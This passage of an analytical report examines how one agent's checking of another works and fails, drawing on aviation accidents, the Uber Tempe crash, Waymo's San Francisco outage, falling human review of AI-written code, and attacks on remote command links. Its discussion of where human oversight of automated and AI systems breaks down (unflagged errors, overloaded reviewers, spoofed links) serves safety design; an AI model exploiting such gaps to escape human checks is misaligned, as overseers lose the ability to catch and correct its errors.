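One remedy is to let monitors see the other agent make mistakes, but this will be difficult with an agent that rarely makes any. Some reliance is also sensible, since checking a very reliable partner less often frees up time for other work. Individual feedback and blinded inspection are more promising for highly reliable automation because they don't depend on the partner performing badly.

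### From laboratory tasks to trained crews

Most participants in the experiments on shared checking were students or other volunteers who had learned the task that day. Sessions lasted from 48 to about 90 minutes, and a missed error harmed nobody. Trained crews, by contrast, know how their equipment tends to fail, and their careers may depend on noticing when it does. A pilot who sees something odd can also ask the other pilot about it, whereas partners in the control-room experiment had to stay silent and learned nothing from each other's checks.

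We would expect trained crews to do better because of these differences, but there are also reasons to expect them to do worse. A tenth of the images in Cymek's screening task contained a target, while only three to five in a thousand real breast screening cases contain cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so the experimental catch rates could be too high. Volunteers may also work harder because they know someone is studying them. In SciTechDaily's *Will Robots Cause Workers To Become Lazier?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot experiment and wants tests with skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

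Studies of pilots show that experience doesn't remove the problem. Professional pilots missed inappropriate automation modes and made errors of omission and commission, and two-person aircrews had no obvious advantage over individuals. We need operating records, rather than simulator studies, to measure how often crews catch each other's mistakes over thousands of ordinary flights.

Applying these results to AI systems requires a further inference, because the robot arm in the circuit-board experiment had no software for recognising defects. The researchers decided which defects it would miss, and the students believed it had inspected the boards. This is a good way to study how people treat a supposedly reliable machine, but a real AI system's errors may be harder to spot than an unmarked scratch. For example, a false claim in a fluent paragraph may give the reader no visible reason to check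 it. *Idle Minds* reports a series of experiments on people working with AI teammates and finds that the effect on social loafing varies, so a company shouldn't assume that the loss of about a fifth in the robot experiment will apply to its own reviewers.

The company could measure the loss instead by planting known errors in the AI system's output and counting how many its reviewers find. Five errors would be too few for a useful estimate. If reviewers caught 66 out of 100, and each catch or miss were independent, the company could estimate their catch rate at roughly 57 to 75 percent for errors of that kind.

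## What accidents and daily operations show

On an ordinary flight, nobody knows how many mistakes the crew made, so nobody can calculate what share they caught. By contrast, an experimenter who hides five defects knows how many an inspector missed. Accident investigators can reconstruct events to the second, but only for flights on which the checks failed.

### What accident reports can't measure

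Suppose airline crews make 10,000 dangerous errors in a year, monitoring catches 99 percent of them, and one in 50 of the rest leads to an accident. That makes 100 missed errors and 2 accidents. If monitoring caught only half of the errors, there would be 5,000 missed errors and 100 accidents. In both cases, investigators would find failed monitoring in every accident, so the proportion of accidents with failed monitoring doesn't show how well monitoring works. The number of accidents is a better guide, but it would also rise if crews made more errors.

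In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major airline accidents to which the crews' actions contributed. In 31 of them, someone in the crew failed to monitor or challenge an error. Better monitoring might have prevented many of these accidents, but the figure doesn't show how many errors crews catch on other flights.

In the same review, the captain was flying and the first officer monitoring in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although airline captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. This comparison bears more directly on mismatches because the captain is responsible for the flight no matter who is flying. When the first officer flies, there is a mismatch, and the captain checks work that the captain must answer for. When the captain flies, the first officer checks someone who has both authority and responsibility.

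Captains may monitor better because they are responsible, or because they find it easier to correct a junior colleague than first officers do to correct a superior. Captains may also choose to fly when conditions are difficult, which would put them at the controls in more accidents regardless of how well either pilot monitored. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate these explanations.

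Measuring how often crews catch errors requires observing flights that end normally. In a study for NASA published in 2010, Dismukes and Berman observed 60 airline flights from a spare cockpit seat. They recorded about 900 deviations from procedure, such as skipped callouts and checklist items, and crews caught fewer than a fifth of them. Most deviations were minor, so crews may still catch a much larger share of the errors that could cause an accident. Pilots also voluntarily report errors and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. These reports can explain how a crew caught an error, but not how often crews do, because pilots choose what to report.

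### How Apache crews check each other

The Apache attack helicopter has two pilots, one seated behind the other. In the European air force unit that Bakx (2010) studied in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, the pilot in the back seat flies and the pilot in the front seat commands the aircraft. The front-seater handles the sensors and weapons but is also responsible for the back-seater's flying, which creates a mismatch between authority and responsibility.

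The conditions for useful redundancy are mostly present. Both cockpits have a display that shows the helicopter's position on a map, so the front-seater can see whether it is heading the right way. Either pilot can fly the helicopter from their own seat, so the front-seater can also intervene. The front-seater mainly watches distant terrain through a sensor with a narrow field of view, while the back-seater watches the area close to the aircraft.

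Bakx interviewed six of the nine pilots in one group, along with five senior staff, and watched recordings of missions and simulator sessions. The pilots often corrected each other. On one night mission over hostile territory, two pilots talked about how tired they were. Minutes later, the front-seater made a vague noise and moved the sensor aimlessly. The back-seater immediately asked whether he was looking at the south side. The front-seater admitted that he had "dropped out for a moment" and had to reorient himself.

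Only the tape recorded this catch, and the pilot who made it wasn't responsible for the mission. Mismatches give one agent a formal reason to check the other, but members of a good crew may check each other without a formal reason. Bakx's unit encouraged this by debriefing crews after every mission, often with the recordings. Front-seaters also had to fly in the back seat occasionally, so they knew what the other job involved.

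Monitoring had drawbacks, though. One front-seater didn't want to give up a cockpit display to check the back-seater's altitude, because he needed the display for video or weapon information. He expected the back-seater to hold the altitude and tell him if it changed. Inexperienced back-seaters could be too busy flying to notice a front-seater's mistakes. Too much checking also caused trouble. One back-seater said that when he was constantly told to do things he was already doing, he began to filter out the instructions and might miss one that mattered.

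Involving more people didn't always help either. During an exercise, several helicopters flew into a no-fly zone because someone had drawn a line on the map to roughly estimate flying times, and the others mistook it for the route. One pilot said that anyone involved in the planning could have stepped in. They were all relying on the same map, so they shared its error.

*Safety in large-scale socio-technological systems* (Bakx, 2016), a later account of the same research, suggests that better displays can weaken checks as well as help them. Crews now talk less because they pass changes to each other through symbols on the screens. A front-seater who enters a new route may assume that the back-seater has noticed it because it appears on both displays. Both accounts draw on one small group and don't report what share of errors crosschecking catches, so they are better evidence of how crews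 crosscheck than of how effective crosschecking is.

Bakx also warns investigators about hindsight. Pilots in this unit expected most corrections to go from the front-seater to the back-seater, because the back-seater's flying follows strict procedures while the front-seater's tactical decisions have no single right answer. After a crash, an investigator could easily mistake a back-seater's silence for fear of a superior.

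### Two checks in conflict over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under a single controller in Zurich. The controller was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but the crews had the authority to fly them. The controller could see both aircraft on radar but could act only by radioing the crews.

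Each aircraft also had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller had no display of these instructions and had to wait for a crew to report them. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

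| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begins to descend. TCAS instructs it to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
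| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the conflict 33 seconds before the collision. He had no official role on this flight and was sitting behind the other pilots, so he could speak up but not take over. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction and told the crew to look for traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left.

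The controller and TCAS had both detected the danger, and either might have prevented the collision if the other had given no instruction. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had descended as it did, about 1,100 feet would have separated them. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

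A second check can contradict the first, although arguments for redundancy usually assume that it either catches an error or does nothing. Over Überlingen, the controller and TCAS were independent enough to give the crew conflicting instructions, and the crew had seconds to choose between them without a clear rule. The BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the system's guide for pilots called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which suggests that the controller should come first.

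The BFU's analysis, as excerpted in *Investigation Report May 2004*, concluded that the only sensible procedure was for the crew to obey TCAS at once and then tell the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to this effect in November 2003. The change settled which instruction a crew should follow when TCAS and the controller conflict, but it didn't remove the mismatch or either check.

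A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave a Japan Airlines crew an instruction that contradicted TCAS. Their aircraft came within 35 feet of another Japan Airlines aircraft, with 677 people aboard the two. Albright (2012) reports that the pilots avoided a collision because they saw each other. Japanese investigators asked for TCAS to be given clear priority, but they published their report eleven days after the Überlingen collision, too late to warn the crews involved.

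The new rule did not settle every case. In 2011, a Germanwings airliner and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a news item that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators attributed the incident to one crew first following TCAS and then switching to the controller's instructions.

The controller at Überlingen noticed the danger too late to guarantee the required separation. A colleague was on duty but had gone to rest and could not help with monitoring. The company had tolerated this arrangement for years when traffic was light at night. *Final Report*, a later review of the BFU's investigation, charts what influenced the controller's dealings with the crews and neighbouring control centres. Investigators can find different missed checks in the same accident, depending on whose actions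 they trace.

### A function that pilots didn't know about

The Überlingen crew knew the instructions from both the controller and TCAS, but in the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had to correct software they had been told almost nothing about. When a sensor indicated the nose was too high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing hadn't described it in the pilots' manual. It had the authority to move the stabiliser, but the pilots were responsible for the flight path.

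On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could feel the nose dropping and see the trim wheels turning beside them. They also had a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. Two switches would have cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain instead countered MCAS more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

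The flight lasted minutes, but each MCAS activation moved the stabiliser a long way in only about ten seconds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. That may be reasonable if nothing else is going wrong, but a crew dealing with several simultaneous warnings needs longer to find a cause that isn't in the manual.

Another crew had caught the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and continued to Jakarta. But the captain's maintenance entry left out both the stall warning and the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew did not learn from the earlier flight. The Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete entry as a contributing factor in the accident.

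Boeing then told airlines how to respond, but on 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. This crew did cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored the power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew more than the Lion Air crew but had lost much of their ability to intervene.

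Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the stabiliser, so that pilots could always overpower it with the control column. The crew is still responsible for movements the software makes, so the mismatch remains, but errors should be rarer and the crew has a better chance of correcting them.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was controlling the car, and Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

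The NTSB found that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist in turn, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. At that point its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the operator. But the operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, since about 6 seconds before the crash. She looked up with about a second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

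The operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a view of a dry road with street lighting. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. *Blind Spot* reports that the system alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for an operator relying on the alert. She could therefore intervene in time only if she noticed the pedestrian without the system's help.

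The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, but Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away redundancy.

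Pairs in laboratory studies don't always catch more problems than individuals, so a second operator might not have saved the pedestrian. Uber's supervision of its operators is easier to fault. A camera inside each car let the company check whether operators were watching the road, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. In the experiments on shared monitoring, people checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance, which Uber could have provided. The recordings might also have shown how often attentive operators stepped in when the system made a mistake.

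After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made the factory-fitted braking available again. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Such a system would depend less on the person monitoring it, though a person would still be responsible for the remaining errors.

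### Code review at a software company

Software companies keep unusually complete records of ordinary work, so they are a good place to look for errors that people caught as well as for failures. A developer who wants to change a company's code usually opens a pull request, which lets a colleague read the change, comment on it and approve it before anyone merges it into the main code. If an AI tool wrote the change, the company can still only hold the developer and the reviewer to account.

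*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, and the number opened per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the announcement.

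| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so the total amount of careful reviewing increased, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. These estimates are rough because they combine shares and volumes that may not cover exactly the same months.

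Unlike the operator in Tempe, who had only seconds to avoid a collision, these reviewers could read every line and refuse any change. But they didn't have time to read everything that arrived. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a fall from 91 to 85 percent is not trivial. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts would probably have risen if reviewers had started approving many obviously broken changes.

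Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate measures how well reviewers check code. A high merge rate can mean that the code is good or that reviewers approve whatever they see. The revert rate depends on how many errors the code contains, how many of those errors reviewers miss, and how many of the missed errors somebody later discovers and undoes. Suppose 4 percent of changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors. Then 1.6 percent of all changes go through with a serious error. If the error rate falls to 2 percent and the catch rate falls to 20 percent, the result is still 1.6 percent. The revert rate could therefore stay the same even though the catch rate has fallen by two-thirds.

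Some errors also never lead to a revert, because developers may fix them in a later change or nobody may notice them until an outage or a security breach. A study by He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes. Code authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but the data didn't show which code each fix repaired. The changes labelled as AI-written may also be skewed towards safer work.

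The drop in human review more likely came from the volume of work, together with the company's decision to hand more reviews to software and approve some changes automatically, than from reviewers approving AI code with little scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging.

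*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than humans' did, perhaps because people often gave some agents simpler tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by humans working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which calculated rates for each project so that the largest wouldn't dominate, found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among the projects that skipped reviews, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. Reviewing bug fixes more often would be sensible if they carry more risk.

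Who submits the code also matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared human review rates across 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the others, but the gap disappeared once the results were weighted by contributor. The people it calls "fleet operators" already had review rates of only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. In a constant set of active repositories, the rate later fell to about 40 percent. A simple comparison of AI and human code would make all of this gap look like an effect of AI, although much of it existed before those tools.

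All of these figures measure whether somebody reviewed the code, not what the reviewer caught. A company could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch in ordinary work by having two of them check the same changes without seeing each other's comments. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of the errors are found by both. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15 errors, which suggests a catch rate of about 67 percent, and the second found 10 of the first's 20, or 50 percent. If the first reviewer's 20 errors are about 67 percent of the total, the code had about 30 errors and both reviewers missed about 5. If some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, both catch rates will look too high, and the company will underestimate how many errors are still in its code.

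## Mismatches that depend on a communication link

Unlike the software reviewers, a pilot on the ground or a remote operator of driverless cars sees only what a communication link delivers, and can intervene only if the link carries instructions to the vehicle in time. An attacker who gains access to the link may be able to falsify what the pilot or operator sees, or send instructions in their place.

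### What a remote monitor needs from the link

The link needs enough bandwidth to carry the evidence of an error and a short enough delay for the monitor to act on it. It also has to be available when something goes wrong. Its messages have to be authentic, meaning they come from the expected sender and nobody has altered them on the way.

People on board pick up a lot of information without a communication link. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, notes that remote pilots can't feel changes in an aircraft's engine vibration, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Designers can compensate by giving operators more sensor data, but this may be more than they can take in.

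Driscoll, Roy and colleagues, in *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, describe a Qantas A380 on which an engine disintegrated. The crew needed 50 minutes to work through the warnings and assess the damage. Five pilots happened to be on board instead of three, so the crew could spare one to look out of the cabin windows. A pilot on the ground would have needed a camera pointing at the right part of the wing, and enough bandwidth for the pictures.

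Delay matters more when the monitor controls the vehicle more directly. For uncrewed aircraft, the delays can add up to a couple of seconds. That is acceptable for sending an aircraft to another airport, but not for keeping its wings level by hand in gusty wind. A ground crew connected to the flight management system, which plans the route, can therefore tolerate more delay than one connected to the flight controls, but it has less power to override whoever is in the cockpit.

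For a check to succeed, the communication link must also be working. In the earlier illustration, the monitor corrected about 61 percent of errors. That figure hardly changes if the link works 99 percent of the time and its failures are unrelated to the errors. But if the link works in only 70 percent of emergencies, for example because an electrical fire can disable both the radio and the controls, the monitor corrects only about 43 percent.

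### Links that report and links that command

A reporting link carries information from the vehicle to the monitor. A command link also carries instructions back, which the vehicle executes. The controller at Überlingen had a link between these two types, because he could instruct the crews but they decided whether to comply.

A remote monitor with only a reporting link can notice an error but needs someone else to correct it. This can work well if a pilot is on board to warn. If the vehicle is empty, the warning is useless until somebody reaches the vehicle.

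An attacker who controls a reporting link can hide a problem or invent one, provoking a wrong intervention by some other route. An attacker who controls a command link can operate the vehicle directly. Both links are at risk of eavesdropping. Driscoll and colleagues cite an Air France captain's report that someone posing as air traffic control tried six times to endanger his aircraft. He believed the attacker chose his flight because he had just radioed that half of his cockpit electronics had failed. This is one captain's interpretation, but false controllers are not rare, and the paper gives a figure of 18 for the UK in 1999.

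The break-even example can show when giving up the power to command is worthwhile. Checking cost 3.5 units per action, including 1 unit for exposure to attack, and a catch rate of 60 percent produced a net gain of 2.5 units. Suppose a reporting link reduces the exposure to 0.2 units, and so the total cost to 2.7. The reporting link is then better than the command link only if the monitor and the people on board together still catch more than 52 percent of errors.

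### How much control an airliner could give to the ground

Aircraft manufacturers and researchers have considered reduced-crew operations, in which an airliner has one pilot on board and support from the ground. Driscoll (2017), an engineer at Honeywell, presented one version of an analysis of these operations at a symposium on safety-critical systems. Another version, written with colleagues at Honeywell and NASA, sets out seven degrees of authority that an aircraft could hand over to the ground.

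| Pilot on board | Crew on the ground | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| In command | On standby | The ground must be able to take over automatically at any time |
| In command | Active second pilot | The ground needs video or some other substitute for a view from the cockpit |
| Active second pilot | In command | The link becomes fully safety-critical and needs a short, steady delay |
| On standby | In command | The pilot needs longer to take over if the link fails |
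| Incapacitated or absent | In command | The ground may have to counter controls that the pilot moved unintentionally |
| Hostile or suicidal | In command | The ground must be able to override everything the pilot could misuse |
| In command | Hostile | The pilot may be unable to stop an attack from the ground |

These degrees don't correspond neatly to the number of mismatches. A mismatch exists if the pilot commands the flight but hands some duties to the ground crew. If the pilot is incapacitated and the ground crew takes over both the flying and the command, the mismatch disappears, but the flight depends entirely on the link.

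Even a ground crew that is only on standby in case a pilot collapses exposes every flight to the risk of an attack or a malfunction, though it helps on only a few. The system has to be running already because an incapacitated pilot can't switch it on. Designers may accept a link that is sometimes unavailable, since the ground will rarely be needed, but they can't accept one that might issue a false command, since that could happen at any moment.

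Driscoll and colleagues argue that a designer also has to choose between letting the ground override a pilot who tries to crash the aircraft and letting the pilot override a hostile ground station, since no system can do both. Whoever decides which situation applies has the final authority. They see no reason to trust ground operators more than pilots, because an attacker on the ground would not die in the crash and could bring down several aircraft.

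Designers can't easily avoid this choice by planning only for illness. A pilot having a seizure may push a rudder pedal all the way and jam it there, so people on the ground would need some of the same powers that they need against a hostile pilot. Those powers would have to cover fuel, landing gear, electrical power and many other systems as well as the flight controls. If all of these were connected to one override system, a fault in it could become a common cause of failure in several systems that used to fail independently.

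Duplicating the link doesn't solve every problem. Suppose each path has an independent 1 percent chance of failing to deliver a message.

| Design | Chance that the aircraft receives no usable message | Could one corrupted path issue a command? |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths, and the aircraft accepts a message from either | 0.01% | Yes |
| Two paths, and both messages must agree | 2% | No |
| Three paths, and two messages must agree | 0.03% | No |

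With two paths, the designer has to choose between keeping contact and rejecting false commands. A third path allows both, but Driscoll and colleagues calculate that it could require room for six antennas, because parts of the aircraft block the signal in some manoeuvres. If an attacker interferes with several paths at once, the figures for independent failures no longer apply. Given all these costs, Driscoll and colleagues doubt that single-pilot airliners would be economically viable, at least if airlines had to refit existing aircraft.

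### Europe's findings on smaller crews

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has studied two ways to fly large airliners with fewer pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the agency concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. This conclusion is not an estimate of how much more dangerous one pilot would be.

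Contractors carried out the underlying studies, and their views are not necessarily the agency's. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The two kinds of flight probably differed in other ways, but a second pilot on board provides strong protection.

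A ground pilot could provide some of it instead. Rutten and colleagues' main concerns about this are the security and reliability of the link and the ground pilot's performance. They consider it unrealistic to give each aircraft its own ground pilot for the whole flight, since that has no apparent benefit over today's two-person crew. A ground pilot would therefore have to cover several flights, with long dull periods and sudden bursts of work. Researchers don't yet understand well enough how either affects performance.

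A pilot resting on board can act as a backup without a data link, but isn't ready immediately. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, report earlier findings that people can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. In a simulator experiment for the same project, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. We can't estimate from one mistake how often this would happen, but Rutten and colleagues think current technology can't always crosscheck this kind of judgement.

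### Five people in a ground station

On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, had an accident while trying to land at West Wales Airport. Lynch, Banks and colleagues use the case in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* to look for lessons for uncrewed ships. The accident happened during a training exercise with five people in the ground control station: a pilot monitoring the aircraft's systems, another pilot concentrating on the reconnaissance mission, an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping a log. The pilot monitoring the systems had decided to land earlier than planned because of gusty crosswinds.

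Lynch and colleagues compared how the operators made their decisions with how they should have made them, and emphasised situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface design. Adding people to the control room does not automatically improve any of these. Remote operators depend on the vehicle's sensors for information, so five people in one station may have little more independent evidence than one.

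They also cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014. Unsafe acts made up 38 percent of the causal factors, and 53 percent of those acts were errors of judgement or decision, or about a fifth of all factors. But there is no comparison with aircraft with crews on board, so we can't tell how many of these errors were due to the crew's distance from the aircraft.

### The San Francisco power cut

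On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could do this on its own, but would occasionally request confirmation that it was making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges a spike in requests and a backlog, which in some cases delayed responses and added to congestion. The company eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull over.

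SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The account doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer and how many were stuck in traffic, so we can't attribute all 1,500 to the backlog.

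Waymo runs both the cars and the remote assistance, so there is a mismatch only if we count them as separate agents. The case is relevant because the check was meant as a precaution and had worked in smaller power cuts. A car that stops and waits for an answer is fairly safe on its own, but hundreds doing so at once can block a city's roads. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so the people trying to clear the roads had to wait too.

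Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars send fewer requests as a result, the remote staff will have less work but will also make fewer checks. The cars will also share this new source of information, so an error in it could affect many of them at once.

### How many vehicles one person can check

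At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, so this example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose each car sends a help request once every two hours on average, and an operator needs 90 seconds to look at the scene and answer. One operator can then answer 40 requests an hour, the number that 80 cars would send.

But 80 cars would be too many, because requests arrive irregularly and a person with no slack can't catch up after a busy spell. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary as a standard queueing model assumes, the average wait before someone starts on a request is:

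*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average handling time and *u* is the share of the time that the person is busy.

| Cars per person | Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 90 seconds |
| 60 | 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 72 | 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 80 | 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Sharing the work greatly shortens waits on an ordinary day. If ten people together cover 400 cars, each is still busy half the time, but the average wait falls from 90 seconds to less than one second because all ten are rarely busy at once.

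Suppose a power cut makes each car ask for help after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the 400 cars would send 2,400 requests an hour, but ten people can answer only 400. Each car therefore gets an answer about once an hour. It drives for ten minutes and waits for 50, so at any moment about 333 of the 400 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff would still leave about 267 standing. To keep up, the company would need at least 60 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

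Changing the software would be cheaper. If the cars had to ask at only one in ten dark junctions, they would send at most 240 requests an hour, which ten people can handle, but nobody would check the other nine crossings.

Driscoll and colleagues make a similar assumption about independence when they estimate how many ground pilots a fleet of single-pilot airliners needs. They allow one for every five aircraft, plus one extra, so 20 aircraft need five on duty. This works if no more than one aircraft at a time needs someone to fly it continuously. If a storm or a shared software fault causes three aircraft to need this at once, only two ground pilots remain for the other 17.

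The same calculation applies to AI agents that pause for human approval. A reviewer may easily keep up when the agents run into unrelated problems but fall hours behind when a service the agents all use breaks down.

### Keeping some of the checks with less exposure

A designer can make the vehicle less dependent on the link by giving it a local fallback, a safe action it takes by itself when no answer comes. Some small aircraft can already land automatically if the pilot is unable to fly. But the automation then has to be good enough to act unsupervised. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself. The fallback also has to remain safe when many vehicles use it at once, a requirement that stopping in the road does not meet.

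One-way reporting suits vehicles with a competent person on board. If the equipment physically can't receive commands, an attacker who breaks into it can't use it to take control. But the remote monitor can't intervene either, even if the person on board has failed. Encrypting the reports would make it harder for an attacker to learn when a vehicle is vulnerable.

If the monitor must be able to give commands, the vehicle can check that each one is authentic before obeying it. This requires secret keys, which Driscoll and colleagues show can be awkward to manage. A leasing company may own an aircraft that an airline rents to a charter operator, whose crew works for a rival, and somebody has to decide whose keys to use. Encryption also adds delay, because each exchange between ground and aircraft involves encrypting and decrypting twice. Authentication does not protect against an authorised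 person who means harm. Requiring a separate approval over another path would help, but it would also require more staff and slow responses.

In checking by exception, which Waymo used for dark traffic lights, a person checks a decision only when the vehicle requests it. This lets one person cover many vehicles, but the person never sees an error that the vehicle hasn't flagged as doubtful. If the vehicle requests help before 70 percent of its errors, and the person catches 80 percent of those in time, checking prevents at most 56 percent of all errors. The test car in Tempe never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path, so it might not have requested help until it was too late. A company could have staff check a random sample of the decisions that vehicles make without requesting help. This would show how many errors go unflagged, but it would take staff time that the company may need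 in the next surge.

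## How laws and rules create, require or remove mismatches

A designer can usually choose which agent carries out a function, but the law often determines who is responsible for it. US aviation law makes the pilot in command responsible for the whole flight, so every function that an airline gives to the automation creates a mismatch. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to have people oversee certain AI systems. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person in a self-driving car to a company, so nobody in the car has to monitor the driving.

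### The pilot in command

The US rule, 14 CFR 91.3, gives the pilot in command both responsibility and "final authority", meaning the right to decide. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the wording has stayed the same for decades. Mismatches in the cockpit have still multiplied because aircraft now do more of the flying.

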